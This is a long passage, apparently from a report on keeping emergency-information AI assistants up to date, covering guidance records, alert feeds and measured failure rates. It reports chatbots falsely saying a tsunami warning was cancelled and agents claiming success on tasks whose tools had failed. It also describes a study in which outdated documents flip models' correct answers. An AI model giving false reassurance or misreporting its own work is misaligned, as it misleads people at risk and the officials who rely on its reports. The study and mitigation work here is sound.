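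Each entry needs at least three dates. The issue date is when the authority published the advice. The start date is when the advice takes effect, which may be later, as with Vietnam's new provinces. The expiry date is the date by which the authority must confirm, replace or withdraw the advice. Each new entry should also name the one it replaces.

Suppose a new respiratory illness appears. The national health agency issues guidance on 3 March and changes it on 9 March. The record would then contain two entries:

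| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RESP-1 | RESP-2 |
| Responsible authority | National health agency | National health agency |
| Place and group | Whole country, general public | Whole country, general public |
| Advice | Isolate for 5 days if ill. Masks not advised. | Isolate for 10 days if ill. Wear a mask indoors. |
| Issued | 3 March, 09:00 | 9 March, 09:00 |
| In force from | 3 March, 09:00 | 9 March, 09:00 |
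| Expires | 17 March | 23 March |
| If it expires with no successor | Keep the isolation advice, stop giving the mask advice | Keep both, and say that a review is overdue |
| Replaces | Nothing | RESP-1 |
| Status on 10 March | Superseded | In force |

The software should work out the status from the dates and links, because officials who type it in by hand will eventually add a new entry and forget to retire the old one. The software can also check that every topic, place and group has exactly one entry in force, and alert the responsible official if it finds two or none. Because of the start date, the agency can load the second entry on the evening of 8 March without the assistant giving the new advice early.

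The first entry stays in the record after 9 March, although the assistant no longer answers from it. Somebody who fell ill on 5 March expected to go out again on the 10th, and the assistant cannot explain what has changed without the old advice. The agency also has to decide whether the longer period applies to people who are already isolating. Drafters can easily forget this, so the form for a new entry should include a field for it.

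An entry can also list the words the public uses for its subject, such as "go bag" or "quarantine". Officials can find more of these words in the questions the assistant failed to answer.

Keeping the record gives officials more work when they are already busy. They are more likely to keep it up if they have to fill in the entry before they can publish new advice on the website. If someone has to copy the advice from the website afterwards, the record will fall behind in the first busy week.

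### When an entry expires

The main purpose of an expiry date is to catch guidance that nobody has reviewed. WHO's 2020 post denying that COVID-19 was airborne had no expiry date. If it had expired monthly, an official would have had to confirm the claim about twenty times before WHO changed its public page. Officials would no doubt have signed some of those confirmations without thinking, but one who had to sign while scientists were publicly disputing the claim might have hesitated.

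How long an entry should last depends on how fast the situation is changing. One or two weeks is reasonable at the start of an emergency. Some of the advice on H1N1 and COVID-19 lasted weeks and some only days, but officials can always replace an entry before it expires. If the periods were much shorter, officials would soon start renewing entries without reading them.

It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when an entry expires and nobody has written a replacement. If the assistant keeps using the expired entry, the expiry date has no effect. If it stops, it could tell people there is no isolation advice because an official forgot to renew the entry on a Friday evening.

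A sensible default is to keep giving protective advice after its expiry date and to stop giving reassuring advice. If nothing had replaced the first entry by 17 March, the assistant would still have told people who were ill to isolate, but it would have stopped saying that masks were not advised. In both cases it would have added that a review was overdue, and the software would have alerted the duty officer.

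This can't be a universal rule, because protective advice has drawbacks too. For example, extending the 2009 school closures by another month because a record entry had lapsed would have been a mistake. The authority should therefore choose the rule for each piece of advice when issuing it. Isolation and masks need different rules, which is another good reason to give them separate entries.

### Taking old pages out of retrieval

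Once the record has a new entry, the operator has to remove the old advice from everything the assistant can search. That includes the main page, any translations and printable copies, and any stored answers based on them. The software should replace the old page with the new one in a single step. If it removes the old page first, people who ask in between get no answer, and if it adds the new page first, the assistant may find both. Removing pages does not erase what the model learned in training, and a model may repeat old advice even when given new evidence.

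Governments have a lot of old web pages. An abandoned page used to do little harm because people rarely found it, but AI search looks for pages that match narrow questions and may use one. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, describe an audit at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Their first example is someone asking Google what it costs to set up a charity. Google's AI summary gave the fees as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online, and the main GOV.UK page on the subject had the correct figures. But the AI had used a different GOV.UK page, which nobody maintained and hardly anyone visited, because that page mentioned charities.

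The department searched for pages that met all four of these conditions:

- nobody had updated the page in five years;
- it had had fewer than 11 views in that time;
- it was a type of page meant to give current information, such as guidance;
- it had no owner, usually because a predecessor department had published it.

The audit immediately found 150 such pages. The department redirected them, some to a notice that the National Archives holds the content. It had considered putting a "withdrawn" banner on each page instead, but people in its user research had skipped over such banners, and it wanted to be certain that AI systems would not use the text. A reader commenting on the post asked whether AI crawlers can also read the archived copies. If they can, commercial chatbots may still find the old text, but the operator of an official assistant can exclude the archive.

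As the department acknowledges, 150 pages is a small fraction of the 700,000 the site had in February 2024. The audit is also poorly suited to finding superseded emergency guidance. Isolation advice that an agency replaced yesterday is days old, has an owner and may have had a million views, so it would fail three of the audit's four conditions. Audits are useful for removing old pages before an emergency, but during one, each new entry has to trigger the removal of the page it replaces.

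The operator should keep press releases on the website but exclude them from retrieval. A press release that announced five days of isolation on 3 March would remain an accurate record of what the department said that day. Press releases are dated, so an AI system should in theory treat them as historical records, but Di Tunno has seen AI systems quote their figures after the department had updated its main guidance.

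The department is also testing a rule that officials review certain pages at least every six months, with a box on each page giving the date of the next review. Everyone in its user research so far has said that the box makes them more likely to trust the page. This is a good reason to make sure the reviews happen, since readers would presumably trust the box just as much without them.

### The Common Alerting Protocol

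Warnings about fires, floods and storms already have a standard format that solves much of this problem. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from an international standards body, defines a message that software can read, so that one warning can set off sirens, television captions and phone alerts at once. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted the same version in ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014), and OASIS was still writing companion guides for it in 2025. Six fields matter most to an assistant:

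| Field | What the sender enters | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, Exercise, System, Test or Draft | Use only messages marked Actual, so that a test never reaches people as a real warning |
| Message type | Alert, Update or Cancel (two further types handle receipts and errors) | Treat an Update as a replacement and a Cancel as a withdrawal |
| References | The sender, identifier and sending time of earlier messages | Retire exactly those messages |
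| Effective | When the information takes effect | Wait until then, or use the sending time if the field is empty |
| Expires | When the information lapses | Stop presenting the message as current |
| Certainty | Observed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely or Unknown | Keep the sender's level when describing the hazard |

The software keeps the warning messages themselves. To find the warnings in force at a given address, it drops any message that a later update or cancellation refers to, and any that has not started or has expired. It then checks whether the address lies inside the area of each remaining message, which the sender can draw on a map as a polygon or a circle.

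Suppose a sheriff orders an evacuation at 14:00. At 16:30 the sheriff sends an update that covers two more streets, refers to the first message and expires at 23:00. From 16:30 the assistant uses only the update. If the sheriff sends nothing else by 23:00, no evacuation message is in force after that, but nobody has said it is safe to go home. The protocol has a separate code, AllClear, for when the hazard has passed, and an assistant should never infer an all-clear from an expiry time.

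The standard makes the expiry time and references to earlier messages optional. If the sender leaves out the expiry time, each recipient can decide when the message lapses, so two official services could give different answers about the same warning. An update without references may leave the old warning active. A government that runs an assistant should require its warning agencies to fill in both fields.

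The certainty field is rough. "Likely" means a probability above about 50%, so it covers both a flood with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance. The field records direct uncertainty about the event but not indirect uncertainty about the evidence, such as when a forecast relies on one broken river gauge. An alert that marks a flood as "possible" may still include a firm order to leave.

The protocol lets one message contain the same warning in several languages, and an update replaces all of them together. This would prevent delays like the one Vermont had with its H1N1 translations, provided the sender has the translations ready.

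Health guidance is rarely issued in this format, although the standard has a category for it. Its explicit fields for what a message replaces, when it starts and when it ends are easy to copy into a guidance record. A record of isolation advice also needs the reason for each change and a link to the evidence, and the standard has no dedicated fields for these.

### How often to refresh the copy

Even if the record is perfect, an assistant may be working from an outdated copy of it. If the software refreshes the copy every night and the guidance changes in the morning, the assistant gives the old advice for the rest of the day. Search engines have the same problem with their copies of web pages, and Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* calculates how much of a copy is out of date on average.

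Suppose guidance changes at random, at an average rate of r changes per day, and the software refreshes its copy every T days. The chance that nothing has changed by time t after a refresh is e^(−rt). Averaging this from one refresh to the next gives the share of time for which the copy is correct, which is (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). The stale share is the rest:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

If guidance changes every three days on average, r is 1/3. With a daily refresh, T is 1 and rT is 0.333, so the stale share is 1 − 0.283/0.333, or about 15%. An hourly refresh reduces it to about 0.7%. When refreshes are much more frequent than changes, the stale share is roughly half of rT, so halving the interval halves the number of stale answers.

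Information about a fire changes much faster than health guidance. Cal Fire issued its five reports on the Ag Fire between 14:22 on 6 February 2026 and 07:00 the next morning, which is one about every four hours. Using that rate for comparison:

| Average time between changes | Refresh daily | Refresh hourly | Refresh every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15% stale | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| About 4 hours | 83% stale | 11% | 1% |

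The fire is only one example, and some of the five reports may have repeated the same figures. Even so, updating guidance once a night is tolerable for taxes but too slow to be useful during a fire.

The timing of refreshes matters as well as their number. If the software refreshes once a day on average but at random times, the stale share for guidance that changes every three days rises from 15% to 25%.

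The formula assumes that changes come at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina followed 270 websites for more than four months and found that this assumption described real pages well. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) still call it the most standard assumption. But *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a study in which most pages changed during American working hours. Changes to government guidance probably cluster in the same way. An agency that always announces changes at 17:00 should not refresh its assistant at 16:00 each day, because each change would take 23 hours to arrive.

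The formula's second assumption, that people ask questions at a steady rate, does more than the first to make it too optimistic for emergencies. People are likely to ask most just after an announcement, when answers are stale, so the stale share of answers is likely to exceed the stale share of time. In the example of the invented illness, with guidance refreshed every midnight, the new advice comes out at 09:00 on 9 March and every answer about isolation is wrong for the next 15 hours. Those hours are 63% of the day, but they probably account for a larger share of the day's questions.

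Search engines also have a limited number of refreshes, and Cho and Garcia-Molina found that, in some cases, visiting a page more often because it changes more often makes the whole collection less fresh. An official assistant should not ration its refreshes this way, because there are few emergency entries and people most need the fastest-changing ones to be right.

It would be better for the publisher to notify the assistant of each change than for the assistant to keep checking. Websites already offer such notices, but the ordinary ones are unreliable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues measured the change notices in sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites publish for search engines. In one large dataset, fewer than one in five notices were followed by a real change, and more than half of the changes came with no notice at all. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as a change.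 Correcting a typo, for example, alters the page but not the advice.

A government can track changes to its guidance better than is possible on the open web because it controls both the publishing system and the assistant. When an official publishes a new entry, the same action can update the assistant's copy within seconds, and the official can mark whether the advice itself has changed. A frequent scheduled refresh is still worth keeping as a backup in case an update notice is lost. If the backup also fails, nothing shows that the copy is out of date, so the software should store the time of the last successful refresh and give it to the model with every question.

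## Making the model use the newest guidance and admit what it cannot see

Even when the record is complete and the assistant's copy is up to date, the language model can still make mistakes in writing the answer. It may apply only part of the new guidance, sometimes mixing in pieces of the old advice. It may also have no information about current warnings, because a feed has failed or nobody connected one, and write as if no warnings were in effect.

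### When the model applies only part of a change

Clinical guidelines are useful for studying this problem because medical bodies publish dated versions that researchers can compare line by line. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes to individual recommendations. In the main experiment, a model received the old recommendation, its year, and supporting passages from the newer guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation.

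GPT-5 then graded the answers. An answer recognised the change if it reflected the change's general direction, and fully incorporated it if it included every clinically important part. Suppose a guideline lowers the age for a screening test from 50 to 45, but only for people with a family history of the disease. An answer that gives the new age and leaves out the family history recognises the change without fully incorporating it. GPT-5 also judged whether each answer was consistent with current guidance. These are the results for six of the 14 models:

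| Model | Recognised the change | Consistent with current guidance | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognised more changes than it fully incorporated. Larger models did better on most measures, but the gap between recognising and incorporating changes barely narrowed. It was 1.5 percentage points smaller for the largest Qwen3 model than for the smallest, which is within the margin of error.

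An incomplete answer can still be safe to follow. Two surgeons checked 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some kinds of change, so these proportions may not hold for the whole test.

Old advice appeared in answers less often than these gaps might suggest. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, kept superseded advice in 5.9% of its answers and combined incompatible parts of the old and new versions in 4.5%. Most of its incomplete answers had some other fault, such as a missing condition.

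How often Qwen3-4B kept old content varied with the kind of change. It did so in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% where the recommendation now covered more people, 9.2% where it covered fewer, and 3.0% where the guideline had only added a recommendation. Presumably the model keeps more when a change leaves most of the old sentence unchanged. It recognised 94.5% of outright replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. There were only 73 replacements, though, and the overall differences in full incorporation between kinds of change could be due to chance.

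Emergency guidance often changes in the ways that left the most old content in place. In July 2021, for example, CDC again recommended indoor masks for vaccinated people, but only in areas with substantial or high transmission. An assistant could easily have given the new advice without mentioning that limit, or kept telling all vaccinated people that they did not need masks indoors.

Zeng and colleagues also tried telling Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of the earlier recommendation. The share of answers that kept old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share consistent with current guidance rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the update hardly changed, going from 58.5% to 59.3%. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it mostly removes old advice and does little to make answers include new advice they would otherwise omit. They tested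 it only on this model, and a stronger one might respond better.

The percentages should not be used to predict how well models will handle public advice, which is in some ways an easier task. Public advice is usually shorter than a clinical recommendation, and Qwen3-4B did worse when the updated recommendation was long. A guidance record also gives the model the new advice itself, whereas ChronoEvo supplied only the evidence for it. ChronoEvo also asked for concise answers, which may have encouraged omissions. Public advice may be harder in another respect, because ChronoEvo always labelled the old recommendation as old, while an official assistant may find old advice on a forgotten page or earlier in the same conversation with nothing to mark it as superseded. Models will probably still tend to give the main advice correctly but omit the conditions attached to it.

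### Marking where old advice ends

Old advice without a clear label can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. It took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and gave the model one outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a strong model, also failed on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously got right.

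Operators normally, and rightly, tell an assistant to answer from the retrieved pages, but this instruction also makes it more likely to follow any superseded page still in the collection. This is another reason to remove old pages, since operators can't rely on the model to ignore them.

Adding a date to the page does not solve the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and changed only the stated date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt gave the date the old advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

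An official assistant should therefore receive an end date, not just an issue date, with any old advice. In the respiratory illness example, the software should send the model the advice to isolate for 5 days marked as issued on 3 March and replaced by the 10-day advice at 09:00 on 9 March. For most questions, it should send only the current advice, adding the old advice when someone has been following it or asks what has changed.

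One way to prevent omissions is for the software to insert the official sentence word for word and leave the model to write only the explanation around it. The answer may read a little stiffly, but the model cannot drop "indoors" from the mask advice. Another option is to list the essential parts of each entry, such as the length of isolation and who must isolate, and have a second model check that the draft contains them all. That check would catch many omissions but not all. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 agreed with the surgeons about full incorporation in 85.3% of cases and was more lenient, passing 57.3% of the answers while the surgeons passed 52.0%.

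### Assistants that misreported live warnings

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. By 2:43 p.m. the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii, according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi. Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, then told users that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe".

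The tsunami warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., and the waves did not arrive until the evening, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). At 9:50 p.m., the Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #1* (2025) still relayed official advice to stay away from the coast. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) announced the end of the threat on 30 July.

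The waves were smaller than predicted and did no major damage, so the error probably hurt nobody. Grok is not an official assistant. The cause of the error is unknown because X did not respond to a request for comment. But four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. It evidently had access to some accurate information but still told other people that the danger was over.

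Users also complained about the AI summaries in Google Search. Google replied that Search updates automatically and was by then showing a dedicated tsunami alert. A separate official alert is a sensible precaution because people can see it even if the generated text is wrong.

An assistant that lacks live information can also answer with something that merely matches the question. In October 2024, Amazon's Alexa gave Media Matters a death toll for Hurricane Milton before the storm had made landfall. In a widely viewed video of a similar answer, Alexa cited a site where fans write about imaginary hurricanes. If the official source has nothing, searching the open web may well turn up false information.

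### A replay of real weather alerts

These incidents show that such errors happen but not how often. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured the rate for one assistant. The study began in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning, when a version of the assistant without alert data said there were no active alerts, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

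Its public data service lists mainly current alerts, so Fadurudeen had to record them as they appeared. His software checked 67 places every ten minutes for four days in October 2026. He built 117 fixed cases from the recordings: 69 with an active alert, 32 in the United States with none, and 16 in other countries. He ran every case through five versions of Stormwise, a preparedness assistant he had built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

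He mainly measured false reassurance, which is an answer that implies there is no danger while an official warning is active. He also measured false alarms, which are answers that imply danger when there is no warning or hazard. He counted any severity rating above "none" in a case without an alert as a false alarm.

| Version | Alert data | Instructions | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
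| Full system | Yes | The assistant's normal prompt | 0 of 66 | 0% |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% |
| Blind | No | Neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral prompt, plus an instruction to say that it cannot see live alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% |
| Plain question | No | None | 0 of 69, but it gave no advice | Not measured |

The plain version avoided false reassurance only because it asked every user what they were preparing for.

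Alert data made the decisive difference. The versions without it still had current weather data, and presumably inferred from a dry afternoon that nothing was wrong. Their answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but unlike the Tucson answer, none flatly denied that there was an alert.

The instruction to disclose did not help. The rate of false reassurance rose from 37.7% to 44.9%, but a rise that small could be chance, so there is no good evidence that the instruction made matters worse. Twelve of the 69 answers said that the assistant could not see live alerts. Fadurudeen counted those as disclosures even if they also reassured the user, so the true rate of false reassurance may be higher.

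These rates don't measure how often the advice was dangerous. Only nine of the 69 alert cases involved an alert rated severe and none involved one rated extreme, while 21 concerned coastal hazards that might not matter to someone well inland. Even with alert data, the full system played down the alert in three of its 66 answers and addressed the wrong hazard in four.

#### Alarm on quiet days

With a neutral prompt, the version that had alert data still raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert, rating the severity "minor" in 27 and "moderate" in one. A little unneeded caution every day is a nuisance, but it is much less serious than telling people to evacuate. The versions without alert data did much worse, each reaching "moderate" in 15 of the 32 cases.

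It is unclear how much harm such false alarms do. Fadurudeen cites surveys about tornado warnings, covering 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, which suggested that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. But people may lose patience faster with a chatbot that raises a concern in every answer.

The normal prompt included an instruction for days without alerts: say so plainly and briefly, and don't invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the normal prompt raised them only from 0% to 3.1%, so other parts of that prompt were also preventing false alarms. Operators should include such an instruction, but can't assume it will be enough on its own.

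### Why telling the model to disclose helped elsewhere

A similar instruction did help in another study. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for instance because a web page had timed out or an attachment was missing. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed to have done the task anyway in 22.8% of answers. Telling them to disclose what they could not do, and to claim nothing they had not observed, reduced this to 9.3%.

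A stricter format that made the model fill in the task's status, the evidence for that status, any limitation, and the next action reduced it to 0.8%. The share of answers graders considered useful also rose, from 74.9% to 98.8%. The format and its wording changed together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the improvement. It also included no tasks where the tool had worked, so it is unknown whether the format would make a model report failures that had not happened.

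The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Zhu and colleagues showed the model an error message, while Fadurudeen's blind versions received no alerts. Models respond much better to an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke tools while six models were using them. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result made no difference.

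This cannot be the whole explanation, because the instructions in Fadurudeen's disclosure version indicated that the model could not see live alerts, and it often described calm conditions anyway. The required format may have contributed. Stormwise had to rate severity as none, minor, moderate, severe or extreme and could not record "unknown", whereas the format that worked best for Zhu and colleagues had a field for limitations. The model could also draw on the calm weather data for a reassuring answer. Neither study tested these possibilities.

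Pressure from users matters too. When the user demanded a choice between fixed options, 85.0% of answers under ordinary instructions from the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested claimed an unsupported success. The rate was close to zero when the user asked neutrally or said only that the matter was urgent. Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, frightened people ask "do I leave, yes or no?", and an operator should test that question with the feed switched off.

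### Test messages mistaken for real ones

Live data can also mislead an assistant. All ten tsunami cases in an earlier build of Fadurudeen's dataset turned out to be test messages from the National Weather Service. He noticed only because the model identified the alert as a test in one answer. The Common Alerting Protocol has a status field that marks test messages, but Stormwise did not check it.

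People have made the same mistake without AI. On 6 February 2018, phones on the US East Coast displayed a tsunami warning after at least one private company passed on a routine monthly test as real, according to Fortune's *New York City Is Warned of an Impending Tsunami* (2018). AccuWeather (2018), one of the companies, said the message's header contained the word "TEST" but the codes its computers read were those of a real warning. The Weather Service insisted it had coded the message as a test, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tsunami alert startles Jersey Shore, East and Gulf Coasts* (2018) reported.

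Both sides may have been partly right. In WHYY's *False alarms highlight weaknesses in national alert system*, Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University, explains that the message was flagged as a test but reused the tracking number of an earlier tsunami warning, which probably confused AccuWeather's software. An assistant's software should therefore hold back a message whose fields contradict each other and alert a duty officer, because mistaking a test for a real warning, or a real warning for a test, could have serious consequences.

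Some sources, such as radio traffic, have no status field. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* describes an app that sent a notification about a "commercial blaze" in Frederick after misinterpreting radio traffic from a firefighters' training exercise. An official assistant shouldn't treat radio traffic as a warning, however quickly it arrives.

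### What the replay shows about measurement

Fadurudeen twice nearly reached the opposite conclusion about disclosure. In a pilot of 16 cases, the blind version with the disclosure instruction produced no false reassurance, so the problem looked solved. But a fault that occurs in 15% of answers has a 7% chance of not appearing in 16 independent trials (0.85 to the power of 16 is about 0.07). In the full study, the rate of false reassurance was 44.9%.

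The other misleading result came from a program that searched the answers for fixed word patterns. By its count, the instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%. When Fadurudeen read the answers himself, he found 57 cases across all versions, 53 of which the program had missed. A program can easily search for "there are no alerts", but an answer can give false reassurance in many other words, for example by describing a pleasant afternoon.

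His labels have weaknesses, which he discloses. He first marked six of the full system's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance. He then wrote a more detailed scheme with seven categories, which reduced the count to zero because those six answers had named the hazard. The distinction is defensible, and he applied the scheme to every answer. But he was the only labeller, he had built the assistant, and he changed the definition after seeing the result. The large difference between the versions with and without alert data is much better supported than the exact zero.

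The study also used only one model and one assistant. The computer recording the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods. The 69 cases came from 59 separate events, and Fadurudeen did not score the quality of the advice. The findings are strong enough to justify giving an assistant alert data, but another assistant could have a very different rate of false reassurance without that data.

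### Separating "none found" from "not checked"

An assistant may have no warning to report because it checked and found none, or because it never checked. If the software gives the model an empty list in both cases, the model has no way to tell them apart. Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish the two and say which applies. The software should do this before the model writes anything:

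| What happened | What the software gives the model | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| The check worked and found a warning | The full warning and its expiry time | The warning and what to do |
| The check worked and found nothing | "Checked at 14:10. No warning in force at this address." | "As of 14:10 there is no official warning for your address." |
| The check failed, or the data is too old | Nothing, because the software blocks the answer | "I can't check warnings at the moment," with a link to the official map and a phone number |
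| The place is outside the area covered | "This service receives no warnings for this place." | The same, with the name of the authority that issues them |

An empty list of warnings should count as "none found" only if the request succeeded, the data is recent and the place lies within the area the feed covers. How recent the data must be depends on the hazard. Hour-old data may be adequate for a heatwave but useless in a flash flood. If an assistant has never had a feed for some kind of warning, as with evacuation orders at Cal Fire, it should always treat that kind as not checked.

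Ordinary testing can easily miss the mistake of treating a failed warning feed as an empty list of warnings. Suppose a town is under a flood warning 2% of the time and the feed fails 5% of the time. If people ask at a steady rate, only 0.1% of all answers give false reassurance (0.02 × 0.05). But of the people who ask while a warning is active, one in 20 will read that there is none. If power cuts or heavy demand during storms raise the failure rate to 30%, three in ten will.

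#### Blocking answers when the feed is down

Telling the model to disclose what information it lacked did not reliably stop it from reassuring people, so the software should replace any generated answer about current danger with a fixed message when the feed is down. The assistant can still explain what to pack or what an evacuation order means, because those answers don't depend on the feed.

It is difficult to recognise which questions depend on live conditions. "Is there a flood warning?" obviously does, but so does "can I take the children to the river this afternoon?" A filter that looks for words like "warning" would miss the second question, and the model might answer it from the weather data alone. It is safer to check the feed for any question that involves a place and a plan to go out, and to display a notice above every answer during an outage. The notice will also appear on unrelated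 questions, such as some about tax. That matters little for an hour, but if outages are long or frequent, users will learn to ignore the notice, so a second route to the warnings is worth paying for.

#### Writing the instruction for a quiet day

The instruction for when a check finds no warning should require the model to state the time of the check and the place it covered, to add no urgency of its own, and to avoid the word "safe". Orders can lag behind a fire, so the lack of a warning means only that the authorities have not announced one. A suitable answer would be: "As of 14:10 there is no official warning for your address. If you see fire or smoke nearby, don't wait for one."

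#### Making sure the warning gets through

The software should filter out test messages before they reach the model, because the model will not always recognize them as tests. Test messages should appear in the logs but never in an answer, and the operator can use the warning agencies' regular tests to confirm that the filter works.

The assistant's length limit must also leave room for a full answer. Stormwise limited each answer to 500 tokens, or pieces of words. Four of the study's 585 calls failed, three of them in places with active alerts. When Fadurudeen ran the failed cases again, they used almost the whole limit, so he concluded that the original answers had probably been slightly longer and been cut off. Places with several warnings at once need the longest answers, so they are the most likely to get no answer. If the assistant fails to produce an answer, the software should display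 the official warning by itself.

Staff need a similar rule about where hazard information may come from. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias, an emergency manager in an Alabama county asked a chatbot for a graphic of where damaging winds might strike, and published it to make people pay attention to a real risk. The disaster researcher Laura Myers says in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) that the graphic was wrong. If an official assistant could retrieve it from the county's website, the assistant would repeat the error under the county's name, so the operator should accept hazard maps and forecasts only from the service responsible for them.

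## Saying what is known, what is not known and what to do

Even an assistant with a complete record and a working feed has to answer people while the authority itself is unsure, which is normal at the start of an epidemic. Officials often fear that they will lose trust if they admit doubt, but the H1N1 vaccine forecasts and the Dallas Ebola cases suggest that they can also lose it by leaving doubt out. Several large experiments have measured how people respond to statements of uncertainty, and the results depend a good deal on the wording.

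### What WHO and CDC recommend

WHO's guideline *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017) tells authorities to give the public explicit information about uncertainties in the risk, the event and the measures against it, and to indicate "what is known and not known at a given time". It also tells them to avoid technical terms and to recommend specific actions that people can realistically take.

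WHO made the advice on uncertainty a strong recommendation, meaning one to follow in all settings, and rated the evidence for it as moderate. WHO's experts made many recommendations strong despite moderate or low evidence, because case reports suggested that the actions were feasible and clearly useful. On uncertainty, they mainly considered evidence that people are harmed when authorities fail to explain what they know and don't know.

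That is a reason to mention uncertainty, but it gives little help with the wording. Sopory, Wilkins and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence Syntheses to Support the Guideline on Emergency Risk Communication*, searched on WHO's behalf for earlier reviews of the subject. They found four of adequate quality, all only indirectly relevant, and concluded that robust evidence was lacking. One of the four recommends giving a probability in both figures and words, because people prefer figures for their accuracy but use words when they tell somebody else. WHO also listed message design as a research gap.

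In its chapter on the psychology of a crisis, the US CDC's *CERC* manual (2014) tells officials to explain what they know, what they don't know and how they are trying to find out. It also tells them to promise only what they control, such as an effort to stop a disease, and never the outcome. CDC's director broke this rule the same year when he said of Ebola, "we will stop it here".

CDC also warns that people under stress miss nuances, remember less than usual and tend to accept the first message they hear. An assistant should therefore open with what to do, in words that are still correct if the person reads no further. The introduction to CDC's *CERC* manual (2018) makes promoting action one of six principles, on the grounds that a useful task calms people and gives them some sense of control. CDC's checklist *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* suggests offering minimum, recommended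 and maximum responses, so that people can choose according to how worried they are.

WHO and CDC did not write their guidance with text-generating software in mind. WHO's guideline dates from 2017, and CDC's *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual* lists no chapter updated since 2019.

### Trust in a number and trust in its source

People who learn that a figure is uncertain may trust it less without trusting its source any less. Some loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, since it is less reliable than it looked. It is worse if people stop trusting the source, because they may then ignore its next warning.

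van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured both kinds of trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw no range but read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

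On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The small differences between the figure alone and the range could be due to chance, but the drops with the vague sentence were too large for that.

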